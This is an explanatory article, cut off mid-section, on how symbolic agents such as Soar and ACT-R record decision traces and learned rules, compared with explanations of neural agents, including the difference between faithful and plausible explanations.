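# Explaining what agents do, step by step: traces in symbolic agents and explanations of neural agents

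## What is a step-by-step explanation of an agent's behaviour?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them over time, usually in pursuit of a goal. Household robots, chess programs and language models that book flights are all agents. A step-by-step explanation of an agent's behaviour follows the agent from its starting situation to its final one and gives the reason for each choice along the way.

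How to get such an explanation depends a good deal on how the agent works inside. A symbolic agent stores its knowledge and its picture of the current situation as explicit symbols and rules. A neural agent computes its actions with a neural network, a large set of numerical weights adjusted by training. The two can behave identically and still leave very different evidence of how they made a choice, as even a small puzzle shows.

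### The vocabulary, on a small puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a disc on top of a smaller one. In this example, three discs (small, medium and large) start on peg A and have to end up on peg C.

*A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) sets out the usual terms for such a task. A state describes the situation as a set of features and values. Here, the features are the discs and the values are the pegs they sit on. The agent starts in an initial state (everything on A) and tries to reach a goal state (everything on C). An operator changes one state into another, for example "move the small disc from A to C". A problem space consists of the states and operators relevant to a goal, and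 behaviour is movement through that space. Since each of the three discs can sit on any of three pegs, the puzzle has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. The shortest route from start to goal takes seven moves.

A state can also include things internal to the agent, such as something it remembers or has just worked out. An operator can therefore be purely mental. For example, deciding to clear peg B first is a step even though no disc moves.

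Symbolic agents of this kind often run on a cognitive architecture, which is the set of memories, decision procedure and learning mechanism that stays the same from task to task. Examples are ACT-R and Soar, which the AI pioneer Allen Newell and two of his students began building around 1980. An architecture needs content to produce behaviour, a relation that Lehman and colleagues write as behaviour = architecture × content. Content is knowledge about the task, such as a rule that prefers any move that frees the peg the medium disc needs.

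Much of the vocabulary used for neural agents comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The central term is the policy, the mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes a deterministic policy, written π(s) = a, which assigns one action *a* to each state *s*, from a stochastic one, π(a|s), which assigns probabilities to the available actions. A policy need not be a neural network, and a table with one row per arrangement would be enough for the three-disc puzzle. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can approximate the policy. The agent's knowledge is then in the network's weights, and no part of the network is designed to represent "medium disc" or "clear peg B".

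### Three things that people call "the steps"

Suppose each kind of agent makes the best first move, putting the small disc on C. Someone who asks for the steps behind that move could want any of the following.

An action log is a record of what the agent observed and did. The log for the whole puzzle has seven entries, and a camera above the puzzle could capture it without any access to the agent. A decision trace is a record of the states, options, choices and rules through which the agent reached its actions. The low-level computation beneath both consists of the operations that the machine physically carries out, which are mostly rule matching in a symbolic agent and layers of arithmetic in a neural agent. The neural column of the table is based on a very small hypothetical network with nine inputs (one for each pairing of a disc with a peg), sixteen intermediate units and six outputs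 (one for each move from one peg to another).

| For the first move | Symbolic agent | Neural agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | All discs on A; small disc goes from A to C | The same entry |
| Decision trace | Options: small disc to B, or to C. Choice: C. Reason: the large disc needs C, so the medium disc must first go to B, so the small disc must stay off B | No such record by default. The six output scores rank the moves but contain no reasons |
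| Low-level computation | Comparisons of each rule's conditions with the contents of memory, such as "disc x is on top of peg p", with x = small and p = A | Nine input numbers, 240 multiplications by weights, some additions and thresholds, six scores |

People often mix these up in ordinary talk. They can mistake a replay of an agent's actions for an explanation, though it contains no reasons, or a full printout of the weights for transparency, though hardly anyone could learn from it why the small disc went to C. A neural agent has an action log like any other agent, and anyone with access to the network can inspect its arithmetic, so the claim that it "has no steps" is too simple. It lacks the middle row by default. Soar, by contrast, works by proposing, selecting and applying operators, so it produces the entries for that row as it runs.

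A comparison from Lehman and colleagues helps explain the gap between the lower two rows. They write that problem spaces are hard to see in a brain viewed as a mass of neurons, just as a book is hard to see through a microscope trained on its atoms. Their theory holds that problem spaces exist at a higher level of organisation. Whether a given artificial network has such a level is an empirical question, and the fact that its lowest level looks like plain arithmetic doesn't answer it.

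### Where the idea came from

Researchers first wrote down a solver's steps as a path through a problem space when they were studying people. Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon had volunteers say their thoughts aloud as they worked on a problem, then studied the transcripts, which they called protocols. *Human Problem Solving*, their 1971 statement of the resulting theory, describes problem solving as selective search. The solver starts at some state of knowledge, picks an operator, arrives at a new state, and continues from there or backs up to an earlier one. Remarks in the protocols fit this description. A volunteer proving a theorem might comment that "it looks like Rule 7 would apply here", which is a judgement about an operator, or decline to go on because an expression had become too complicated, which is a judgement about a state.

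The order of steps can reveal a lot about how someone solves a problem, as one of Simon and Newell's tasks shows. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a digit, and the solver is told that D is 5. That leaves 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. Many people still finish within ten minutes, and they fill in the letters in roughly the same order, with T first and O last. Simon and Newell explain this order by a rule of thumb, which is to work on the column with the fewest unknowns. The rule gives six of the letters without trial and error. Someone who tried assignments at random might reach the same answer but would have no reason to follow that order.

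The two men also had a strict idea of what an explanation is. They observed that predicting that a rabbit will come out of a magician's hat does not explain how it got there. Their early program, the Logic Theorist, could prove theorems in logic, which showed that its processes were sufficient for the task. But in their view, it explained human problem solving only to the extent that people used the same processes.

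A protocol is still an imperfect record. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that thinking aloud gives a direct trace of the information a person attends to, but only an indirect trace of the process that uses it. As a task becomes routine, people can report fewer of the intermediate steps, and may be unable to report any.

The method fell out of favour in cognitive science largely because coding transcripts by hand is so slow, but language models have recently made it much faster. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 640 people thought aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Language models turned the transcripts into graphs whose nodes are the numbers still available and whose links are mostly arithmetic operations. Two human coders averaged about eight and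 a quarter hours each to code 50 attempts. A model coded all 4,947 usable attempts in under two hours for $74, though it agreed with the humans somewhat less than they agreed with each other. Thinking aloud slowed people from about 118 to 125 seconds per problem, but there was no sign that it changed which problems they found hard.

That study also illustrates two limits that apply to machines as much as to people. The researchers had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the participants said nothing relevant, so a solver can evidently get through a problem without leaving a trace. The graph format also presupposes that people solve the task by search, as Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge, so an analyst who uses it will find searches even where people solved the task another way.

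### What an agent would need in order to explain itself

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, turned this tradition into a specification for machines. Their leading example is a robot that carries out a long military mission and then answers a supervisor's questions about it. They require four abilities of such an agent:

1. It can explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, why it preferred one of them, and what it expected from each.
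2. It can report the actions it carried out, in more or less detail as the listener needs, and relate them to its goals, plans and inferences.
3. It can explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and can discuss what it would have done had things gone otherwise.
4. It can put all this in terms that people find familiar, such as beliefs, goals and activities.

An action log would cover part of the second item and very little of the rest. If somebody knocked the small disc back onto A mid-puzzle, the log would show an odd extra move but wouldn't explain the surprise or the new plan, as the third ability requires.

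Langley and colleagues then name three components that the agent must have. It needs a representation of states, actions, plans and choices in terms that can support an explanation. It needs an episodic memory that stores the options and values it considered, its reasons for choosing, its actions, and the anomalies that made it replan. Finally, it needs a way to interpret a question, retrieve the relevant part of that memory and report it intelligibly. They liken the episodic memory to Newell and Simon's think-aloud protocols, except that the agent keeps it for later questioning. In 2017 they knew of no system that met all four requirements.

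The specification explicitly assumes that the agent plans by searching a problem space. For such an agent, the question "which alternatives did you consider?" has a definite answer. A neural agent that computes a move from an arrangement in a single pass may never have considered an alternative in that sense. It would then fail the first requirement because of its design, however much people could learn about its workings by other means. So the list describes well what people want from an explanation, but it is not a neutral basis for comparing the two kinds of agent.

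Langley (2019) sets a stricter standard in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*. He argues that when the decision procedure itself is not interpretable, a plausible rationalisation after the fact does not count as an explanation; only genuine insight into why the agent acted does. He adds that opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice". His standard for what counts as an explanation seems right, but his claim about opaque policies needs evidence, because it is partly a prediction about what researchers can recover from a trained network.

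### Faithful and plausible explanations

Langley's first claim depends on the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard terms: an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the behaviour, and plausible if people find it convincing.

The Tower of Hanoi shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. From the standard start, a planner that reasons as in the table above makes exactly the same seven moves as an agent that follows a mechanical rule. On odd-numbered moves, the second agent moves the small disc one place round a fixed circuit, from A to C to B and back to A. On even-numbered moves, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the small disc. "The small disc went to C so that the medium disc could use B" is a faithful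 explanation of the planner's move. It is just as plausible for the second agent, but false. The second agent moved the disc to C because the move was odd-numbered and C came next on the circuit, which hardly sounds like a reason.

The two agents have the same action log, but they behave differently from another starting position. If the small disc starts on B and the others on A, the planner moves the small disc to C, whereas the trickster moves it to A. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) makes it a principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do on related inputs.

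People also produce plausible but unfaithful explanations. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often answer such questions from a general theory of what would be a sensible cause, not from memory of the process. They acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. Ericsson and Simon replied that reports go wrong in this way when people are asked about something they never attended to. On this account, thinking aloud during a task is more reliable than giving reasons afterwards.

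The same mismatch occurs in language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give a wrong answer with a faithful account of how it got there, or a persuasive account that omits what drove the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg regard the second case as the dangerous one. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's actual reasoning.

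On their view, human approval therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matched the process would already understand the process. Langley and colleagues, however, would evaluate explainable agents largely by people's ratings of clarity, suitability and trust. Those ratings are useful, but they measure plausibility. Langley and colleagues also propose testing whether people can predict the agent's later behaviour. This comes closer to measuring faithfulness, although a person might predict well from an explanation that gets the mechanism wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers still assess faithfulness through proxies whose results can vary between tasks and models.

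Jacovi and Goldberg caution that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, and that the claim that a system is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. This applies to a symbolic agent's trace too. The agent writes the trace while deciding, which is a good reason to expect it to be faithful, but the trace can still omit steps or describe them at a misleading level. A neural agent starts with no decision trace, and researchers may or may not be able to recover one. For both kinds of agent, the question is whether someone can explain the options and reasons behind an action in terms people can follow, and show by something other than the explanation's persuasiveness that the action came about that way.

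## How does a symbolic agent record its path from the initial state to the goal?

Every choice a Soar agent makes goes through the same stages, and the program can print what changed at each one. This printout is the agent's decision trace.

### The decision cycle

Soar holds the current situation in working memory as a collection of small facts, such as "tile 6 is in the centre cell". The agent's skills are rules, which are if-then statements that fire whenever their conditions match those facts. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, divides each decision into five phases:

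1. Input: new data from the senses and from long-term memory enter working memory.
2. Elaboration: rules fire in parallel, in waves, until no new ones match. Some draw inferences (an object less than eight inches away is close enough to pick up), some propose operators, and some evaluate the proposals.
3. Selection: a fixed decision procedure picks one operator, or finds that it can't.
4. Application: rules for the chosen operator change working memory, for example by adding a command to move forward.
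5. Output: the commands go to the motor system, and the cycle starts again.

Soar uses separate rules for the grounds for considering an action, the grounds for preferring it and the action's effects. Many other rule-based systems pick a single rule on each cycle and fire it, so one rule contains all three. In Laird's example, an agent is building a tower of blocks. One rule proposes unstacking each block that has nothing on top of it, and another rejects the proposal if the block is already part of the tower. Someone reading a trace can therefore see both that the move was possible and what ruled it out.

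### How preferences settle a choice

A rule influences the choice of operator by creating preferences. An "acceptable" preference makes an operator a candidate. "Reject" and "prohibit" rule it out, and "require" means it must be chosen. "Better" and "worse" compare two operators, while "best" and "worst" rate one against all the other candidates. "Indifferent" means that the agent can take any of the operators, and a numerical version biases the random choice among them.

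The Soar manual gives the order in which the decision procedure applies these statements. If exactly one operator is required, Soar selects it immediately, unless a rule also prohibits it. Otherwise the procedure collects the acceptable operators, drops the prohibited and rejected ones, and then drops any that are worse than another candidate. If some of the remaining operators are "best", it keeps only those. Then it drops the "worst" ones, unless that would leave nothing. The process stops as soon as one operator is left. If several remain at the end and all are mutually indifferent, Soar picks one, by default at random.

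Because of this order, an operator rated better than a "best" one takes precedence over it. The manual calls this counter-intuitive, and it is easy to misread in a trace.

The procedure contains no knowledge of any task, so any task-specific reason for a choice must have come from a rule, which a trace can identify by name. But the name is only a label; according to the manual, Soar works the same way whether the programmer calls the objects "blocks" or "chandeliers". A misleading rule name would make the trace misleading too, so a careful reader also checks the rule's conditions.

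### Impasses and substates

Sometimes the preferences don't settle the matter, or the agent has chosen an operator but has no rules for carrying it out. Soar calls this an impasse. The current version distinguishes four types:

- A tie: several operators are acceptable and nothing separates them.
- A conflict: one preference makes A better than B while another makes B better than A.
- A constraint failure: rules require two different operators, or both require and prohibit the same one.
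- No change: either no rule has proposed an operator, or the agent has selected one that it cannot yet complete.

A tidying robot might select an abstract operator such as "fetch" without having a rule that performs it directly, so it has to work out the smaller steps. A no-change impasse can also mean that a physical action is still under way, in which case the agent usually waits.

When Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a substate, a temporary workspace with a description of the problem and a link to the state above it. In the substate, the agent proposes, selects and applies operators as usual, and it may reach another impasse and create a further substate below. A reader can tell from the type of impasse what the agent lacked at that point. Most action logs don't record this, so a pause in one could equally be deliberation, a slow motor or a crash.

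In a tie, the substate often contains a look-ahead search, in which the agent tries out the tied operators on an imagined copy of the situation. The Soar tutorial's chapter on planning, Soar's *Part V*, builds one in these steps:

1. For each tied operator, a rule proposes an "evaluate" operator. These are indifferent to one another, so choosing which to run first doesn't cause a new tie.
2. No rule can produce the evaluation directly, so a second impasse opens a second substate.
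3. The agent copies the original state there and applies a copy of the operator being tested.
4. Rules judge the result. If they can't yet judge it, the search continues from the imagined state.
5. The evaluation goes back up, where other rules turn it into a preference. Success becomes "best", failure becomes "reject", and numerical scores become "better", "worse" or "indifferent".

Soar stops searching as soon as its preferences are sufficient to choose an operator. If two operators are tied and the first one fails, Soar selects the second without evaluating it. The explanation for this choice is then that the first operator failed and Soar had found nothing in the second's favour.

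An outside event can also end the deliberation. In the manual's example, an agent is working out whether to move block A or block B when a child throws A out of the window. The choice is now obvious, so the substate disappears. A trace would show the reasoning followed immediately by an action, even though the reasoning didn't cause the action.

### The first five cycles of the eight puzzle

The eight puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three board, and the player slides tiles into the gap. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *SOAR*, print a trace of an agent that starts on this problem with nine rules:

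```
Start      Goal
2 8 3      1 2 3
1 6 4      8 _ 4
7 _ 5      7 6 5
```

Seven of the rules define the task, and the other two guide the search. One of these gives a "best" preference to any move that puts a tile in its goal cell, and the other gives a "worst" preference to any move that undoes the previous one. At that time, Soar also used preferences to select the problem space and the current state, so each move took two cycles, one to choose the operator and one to adopt the board it produced. Current versions select only operators.

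| Cycle | What the trace records | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The goal is to solve the eight puzzle | What is the agent trying to do? |
| 1 | A rule suggests the eight-puzzle problem space, and Soar selects it | Why does it consider tile moves and nothing else? |
| 2 | Rules set up the goal board and the starting board, S1, which Soar selects | Where does the path begin, and what is it aiming at? |
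| 3, first wave | One rule fires three times and proposes 6 down, 7 right and 5 left | Which options did it have? |
| 3, second wave | A rule rates 6 down "best", because 6 would land in its goal cell | Why this operator? |
| 3, decision | Soar selects 6 down | Why not 7 right or 5 left? (Neither had a "best" preference.) |
| 4, first wave | A rule creates a new board, S2, with 6 and the gap swapped | What did the operator change? |
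| 4, second wave | A rule fires seven times to copy the seven unmoved tiles | None of the "why" questions |
| 4, decision | S2 becomes the current state | Where does the path go next? |
| 5, proposals | A rule proposes 8 down, 1 right, 4 left and 6 up | Which options did it have? |
| 5, evaluation | A rule rates 6 up "worst", because it would undo the last move | Why not this operator? |
| 5, decision | Soar reports a tie and creates a subgoal (the older name for a substate) | Why deliberate here? |

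The current decision procedure would give the same results in cycles 3 and 5. In cycle 3, all three operators are acceptable and none is rejected or worse than another, so the test for "best" leaves only 6 down. In cycle 5, no operator is "best", because the gap is in the centre, where the goal board has no tile. The test for "worst" removes 6 up, leaving three candidates. No preference makes them indifferent, so the result is a tie.

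Soar distinguishes a tie from indifference, which is useful for explanation. It picks at random only when a rule has explicitly marked the choice as unimportant, and it creates an impasse when the agent has no reason to prefer one option.

Seven of the trace's 26 lines record copying tiles that didn't move. These lines are accurate but don't help answer any "why" question, and such clutter is one reason people find raw rule traces hard to read.

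### From the tie to the goal

To break the tie, the agent can look one move ahead and score each result. In Laird and colleagues' scheme for this puzzle, a move scores 1 if it brings a tile into its goal cell, −1 if it takes a tile out of its goal cell, and 0 if the tile is out of place both before and after. Moving tile 4 left scores −1 because tile 4 is already in its goal cell. Moving tile 8 down and moving tile 1 right both score 0, so the agent marks them as indifferent and Soar picks one at random.

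Suppose it picks 8 down. The search-control rules then settle every remaining move without another impasse, because each one puts a tile in its goal cell:

```
S1        6 down    8 down    2 right   1 up      8 left
2 8 3     2 8 3     2 _ 3     _ 2 3     1 2 3     1 2 3
1 6 4     1 _ 4     1 8 4     1 8 4     _ 8 4     8 _ 4
7 _ 5     7 6 5     7 6 5     7 6 5     7 6 5     7 6 5
```

Each move shifts one tile by one cell. Tiles 1, 2 and 6 each start one cell from their goal positions and tile 8 starts two cells away, a total of five cells, so no solution can be shorter than these five moves.

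If the random pick is 1 right instead, the same rules and scores move tiles 1, 2 and 8 around the same four cells in the opposite direction: 1 right, 2 down, 8 left, 1 up, 2 right, 8 down, 1 left, 2 up. The agent still reaches the goal, but it needs nine moves and resolves three more ties.

In the five-move run, the agent moved 8 down because it looked only one move ahead, found two moves with equal scores, and chose between them at random. An onlooker would probably say that 8 had to leave the top row to make room for 2. That is a good reason for the move, and an agent that searched further ahead might have made it for that reason. As an explanation of this agent, though, it is plausible but not faithful, like the planner's explanation when applied to the mechanical Tower of Hanoi player.

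The trace also records that the agent judged the two moves equally good, even though one led to a solution four moves longer. A trace can be entirely faithful and still record a bad judgement, so a reader learns from it why the agent acted but has to decide separately whether the action was right.

### The path is only part of the search

The five-move path omits some of what the agent did. At the tie, the agent also imagined moving 1 right and 4 left, and neither resulting board appears on the path. The omitted part grows quickly when the agent has less knowledge. Laird and colleagues also print a short trace without the two search-control rules, in which the agent tries three moves from S1, returns to one of the resulting boards, and tries three more from there. By then it has visited seven boards, but only three are on the path to its current one.

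Deeper look-ahead adds far more. The Soar tutorial describes a planner for a water-jug puzzle that meets a tie at almost every step and searches through a growing stack of substates. When the planner finds a solution, it can use that solution only for the most recent tie and has to find it again for the tie above. To prevent loops, the tutorial adds a rule that treats any repeat of a state already in the stack as a failure.

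Dead ends can also occur in the agent's real moves. In the puzzle in *Part IV* of the Soar tutorial, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank that has any missionaries. The beginner's program crosses at random and soon reaches a forbidden arrangement. The tutorial's remedy is to undo the last crossing and try another. An action log of such a run therefore includes crossings that aren't part of the solution and the crossings that reversed them.

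The successful path is enough to explain how the agent reached the goal. Explaining why it did not take another route also requires a record of the dead ends, because the agent often avoids a move after trying it, either in simulation or by acting, and failing.

### What the agent itself can remember

Most of what a trace records soon disappears from the agent. A preference created by a proposal or evaluation rule lasts only while the rule's conditions hold, so the "best" preference that led the agent to move tile 6 disappears once the tile has moved. When the agent resolves a tie, Soar deletes the substate, including the imagined boards and their scores. Only results passed up to a higher state survive. In a tie, these are mostly preferences, which disappear when the board changes. Unless the agent learns a new rule from the episode, through a mechanism called chunking, it has to repeat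 the whole evaluation if it meets the same board again.

Soar has an episodic memory, which automatically stores a snapshot at the end of each decision. The agent retrieves an episode by partially describing it, such as "tile 6 at the bottom and the gap in the centre", and can then step forwards or backwards through neighbouring episodes. Laird lists reconstructing and debugging a course of action among the memory's uses. To save space, Soar stores only what changed between consecutive episodes, and the agent can also leave out details such as fast-changing sensor readings.

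But the snapshots cover only the top state and exclude the substates that impasses create, as Laird notes in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022). They should also lack evaluations such as "best", because Soar keeps these in a separate preference memory that rules can't inspect. The puzzle-solving agent could thus recall moving 8 and the board before and after, but not that it had compared three moves, that two of them had tied with scores of 0, or that it had chosen at random.

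If an engineer has the program print every rule firing, preference and impasse, the external log can hold a complete record of a decision even if the agent no longer has the reasons for it.

Langley and colleagues ask for an episodic memory that keeps the agent's options and reasons, which Soar's does not do by default. A programmer could probably get closer by adding rules that copy the options and scores into the top state before the substate closes. Even to undo its last move, the agent in the missionaries-and-cannibals program needs extra rules that record what the move was.

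Without such rules, an agent asked about an old decision could retrieve the board and run the look-ahead again. This would often produce the right reasons, but it might not if the agent had since learned new rules or made a different random choice the second time. The answer would be a reconstruction, with the same weakness Ericsson and Simon found in reasons people give after the event.

### ACT-R records numbers where Soar records reasons

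ACT-R, the other long-established cognitive architecture, is mainly meant to model human thought and its timing. Anderson, Bothell and colleagues (2004) give the classic account. ACT-R also has rules and a working memory, but it fires only one rule per cycle, and each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds of simulated time.

The *ACT-R Tutorial* (2005) gives an example of such a trace. A model has to decide whether it has studied the sentence "The lawyer is in the store". At time 0.000 it selects a rule called Find-Person, which fires at 0.050, and it then selects Attend-Person. The trace shows the order and timing of the steps, and the rule names suggest what each step is for. These lines don't show which other rules matched or why they weren't selected.

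They lost on a number. Each rule *i* has a utility, U_i, and the rule that fires is the matching one with the highest value of

U_i + ε

where ε is random noise. *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* describes utility as, in effect, a priority that changes with experience. The usual way to update it appears in *Introduction to ACT R*, a set of course notes. When a reward R arrives, each recently fired rule changes by

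U_i ← U_i + α(R − Δt − U_i)

where α is the learning rate and Δt is the time since the rule fired. For example, take a rule with a utility of 4 and a learning rate of 0.2. If a reward of 10 arrives two seconds after the rule fires, its utility rises to 4 + 0.2 × (10 − 2 − 4) = 4.8. The new number reflects the reward but keeps no record of when it came or what it was for.

An earlier version of the theory was a little more informative. *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, a study of how people sort objects into categories, uses it to model the choice between applying a rule and comparing an object with remembered examples. The formula is

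U_i = P_i G − C_i + ε

where P_i is the estimated probability of success, G the value of the goal and C_i the expected cost in time. With these parts available, a reader could at least tell whether an option won because it was quicker or because it was more likely to work. The newer formula merges the two into a single value.

Noise in ACT-R's utilities adds a further difficulty. If two matching rules have utilities of 5.1 and 4.9, and the noise on each has a standard deviation of 1, the rule with the lower utility will fire about 44 per cent of the time, solely because of the noise. Soar can also choose at random, but only after a rule has declared the options indifferent, and that declaration appears in the trace. In ACT-R, one rule fires without an impasse whether the utilities are nearly tied or far apart.

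Facts work in a similar way. ACT-R calls its stored facts chunks, which have nothing to do with the learned rules that Soar calls by the same name. When several facts match a request, ACT-R retrieves the one with the highest activation. Leaving out a term for imperfect matches, the activation of fact *i* is

A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji + ε, with B_i = ln(Σ_k t_k^−d)

The base level, B_i, reflects how often and how recently the model has used the fact. Here t_k is the time since the fact's *k*th use, and *d* is a decay rate, usually 0.5. The middle term adds activation from the current context, where each item *j* has a weight W_j and a strength of association S_ji with the fact. Activation also determines how long retrieval takes, T_i = F e^(−A_i), where F is a scaling factor.

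Suppose the model has used a fact twice, 4 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago. Ignoring context and noise, the fact's activation is ln(0.5 + 0.1), or about −0.51, and with F = 1, retrieval takes about 1.7 seconds. If the model doesn't use the fact for another 100 seconds, activation falls to about −1.78 and retrieval takes about 5.9 seconds. These predictions are useful to psychologists, who can compare them with the delays of real people. But the trace explains why this fact came to mind and not another only by showing that its activation was higher. Explaining why it was higher would require the history of each fact's use.

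That history isn't available to the model itself either. Laird describes a "wall" in both architectures between an agent's knowledge and the numbers the architecture keeps about that knowledge. Rules can't test a utility or an activation directly, although an agent may get some indication from how long a retrieval takes. An experimenter can inspect these numbers directly.

Soar also has numbers of this kind. Its long-term memory for facts uses activation, and reinforcement learning can adjust its numerical preferences. Soar uses these preferences only when its other preferences fail to settle a choice, but a decision that depends on them is no easier to explain than one in ACT-R. The trace will show that one operator had a higher expected reward than another, but not the experience that produced the difference.

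## What does a learned rule keep of the reasoning that produced it?

A Soar agent loses the reasoning in a substate once it resolves the impasse, but it can keep the outcome through chunking, which turns the episode into a new rule called a chunk. The next time the agent meets a similar situation, the chunk fires and supplies the answer in one step. This makes the agent faster, but a trace of its later behaviour no longer contains the reasoning behind the rule.

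### From a substate to a rule

Chunking begins as soon as a rule in a substate creates a result, meaning a fact or preference that belongs to a higher state. The manual's chapter on learning, Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, describes what happens next:

1. Soar looks at every fact that the rule's conditions tested.
2. If a fact belonged to the higher state, Soar saves it as a condition for the new rule.
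3. If a fact existed only in the substate, Soar finds the rule firing that created it and examines that firing's conditions in the same way.
4. When there are no local facts left to trace, the saved facts become the new rule's conditions and the result becomes its action. Variables replace the particular objects, so that the rule can apply to others.
5. Soar adds the rule to the agent's memory immediately.

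The manual calls the search in steps 1 to 3 backtracing. The resulting chunk leaves out everything that existed only in the substate, including the intermediate facts, the operators chosen there and their order. In some real-world agents, one chunk replaces hundreds of rule firings.

Laird explains that the kind of rule an agent learns depends on the impasse. If several operators were tied, the rule creates preferences between them. If the agent had no operator to propose, the rule proposes one. If the agent couldn't carry out the operator it had selected, the rule carries it out.

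*Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1986) works through an example from the eight puzzle. The agent wants the gap in the centre of the board. In a substate, it imagines sliding tile 8 to the left, sees that this puts the gap there, and marks the move as a success. The resulting chunk tests whether a move puts the gap where the agent wants it and whether every tile is either in place or irrelevant for now. It doesn't test the tile's number or location, because the agent never examined them. Most of a chunk's generality comes from such omissions, so its conditions are a fairly good guide to which facts mattered.

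In the 1980s, a chunk's conditions were a less reliable guide to what its result depended on. The original version of chunking collected everything the agent had examined in the substate, whether or not it contributed to the result. If the agent explored a dead end, the facts it checked there could become unnecessary conditions of the rule. Backtracing, which was experimental at the time, removes them. This makes the conditions more relevant, but someone who wants to know why the agent avoided another route won't find any sign in the chunk that the agent tried it.

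Replacing many steps with one does not always save time. *Chunking in Soar* describes a rule that moves one tile and copies the positions of seven others. The rule would have seven interchangeable conditions, which the seven tiles could match in 7! = 5,040 ways. Soar avoids this problem by collapsing the seven conditions into one and splitting the rule in two. But Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom found that chunks could still slow an agent down severely even as they reduced its number of steps. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* attributes all such slowdowns to information lost during learning, and presents a modified algorithm whose rules provably take no more work to use than the reasoning they replace, up to a bound. The information a chunk leaves out can therefore affect the agent's speed as well as what a person can learn from the trace.

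### Learning from a single example

Chunking is closely related to a method called explanation-based generalization. When Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) described it, most machine learning research relied on large numbers of examples and used no knowledge of the domain. Explanation-based generalization needs only one example, plus a theory of the domain. The program uses the theory to explain why the example belongs to a concept, then keeps the features on which the explanation depends. Given one red cup, it might explain that the object is a cup because it is light, stable and able to hold liquid, and ignore its color.

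Soar's developers had arrived at chunking independently. Rosenbloom and Laird (1986) concluded in *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar* that the two methods were similar but not the same. The agent's existing rules correspond to the theory in explanation-based generalization, and the rule firings in the substate correspond to the explanation. Unlike a rule distilled from thousands of examples, a chunk therefore has a derivation from a particular episode, which an engineer can inspect if someone has kept it.

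### Which things have to be the same?

To turn one episode into a general rule, Soar has to identify which details were essential. Suppose an agent tests that two objects are both in the kitchen. The facts alone don't determine whether the rule should require the objects to be in the same room or specifically in the kitchen.

Older versions of Soar built rules from the facts alone. They replaced each internal label with a variable, using the same variable wherever that label appeared and different variables for different labels, and left numbers and words unchanged. *Chunking in Soar* describes this as "guessing which identifiers must be equal". The guesses were deliberately cautious, so the rules could be too specific.

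The current method, explanation-based behaviour summarization, also uses the rules that fired. For each firing, Soar stores the variables in the original rule and any limits on their values, such as "less than 7". It then works out which variables across the whole episode refer to the same object. The manual calls such a set of variables an identity. Two variables share an identity in either of these cases:

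- They have the same name within one rule firing.
- One rule creates a fact and another rule tests that fact, and the variables occupy the same position in it.

Two variables don't share an identity just because they match the same value. In the manual's example, two rules each contain a variable called *y*, and both happen to match the number 3. The variables still have separate identities, because nothing in the reasoning required the two numbers to be equal. But if one rule creates a fact with a variable in it and another rule requires a specific value there, Soar keeps that value in the chunk.

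The manual compares the two methods on an agent that does arithmetic. The old version learned 1,263 rules and the new one learned 8. The difference is easy to see in the rules for a subtraction such as 500 − 267, where the right-hand column has to borrow across a zero:

| What the rule tests or produces | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Top digit in this column | 0 | Any digit smaller than the one below it |
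| Bottom digit in this column | 7 | Any digit |
| Top digit one column to the left | 0 | Any digit less than 1 |
| Top digit two columns to the left | 5 | Any digit that is at least 1 |
| Answer for this column | 3 | The difference after borrowing ten |

The old rule is an entry in a lookup table. Someone reading it would learn that these digits give 3 but would have to guess why. The new rule applies more widely and also keeps some of the reasons, because it includes the comparisons that make borrowing necessary and possible.

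Some reasons still can't be expressed in a learned rule. Suppose one rule in the substate adds two numbers and another accepts the total only if it is less than 5. Soar's rule language can't state "the sum of these numbers is less than 5" as a condition, so if the numbers were 1 and 3, the chunk will require exactly 1 and 3. It will give the right answer whenever it applies, but it won't include the limit of 5.

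### Five rule firings and the chunk they produced

Soar has a command called "explain" for inspecting how a chunk came about. Its reference page, Soar's *explain*, prints the record of a chunk from an agent that moves blocks with a gripper. The agent has selected the operator pick-up but has no rule that performs it directly, so it enters a substate. Five rules fire there, which Soar numbers 27 to 31:

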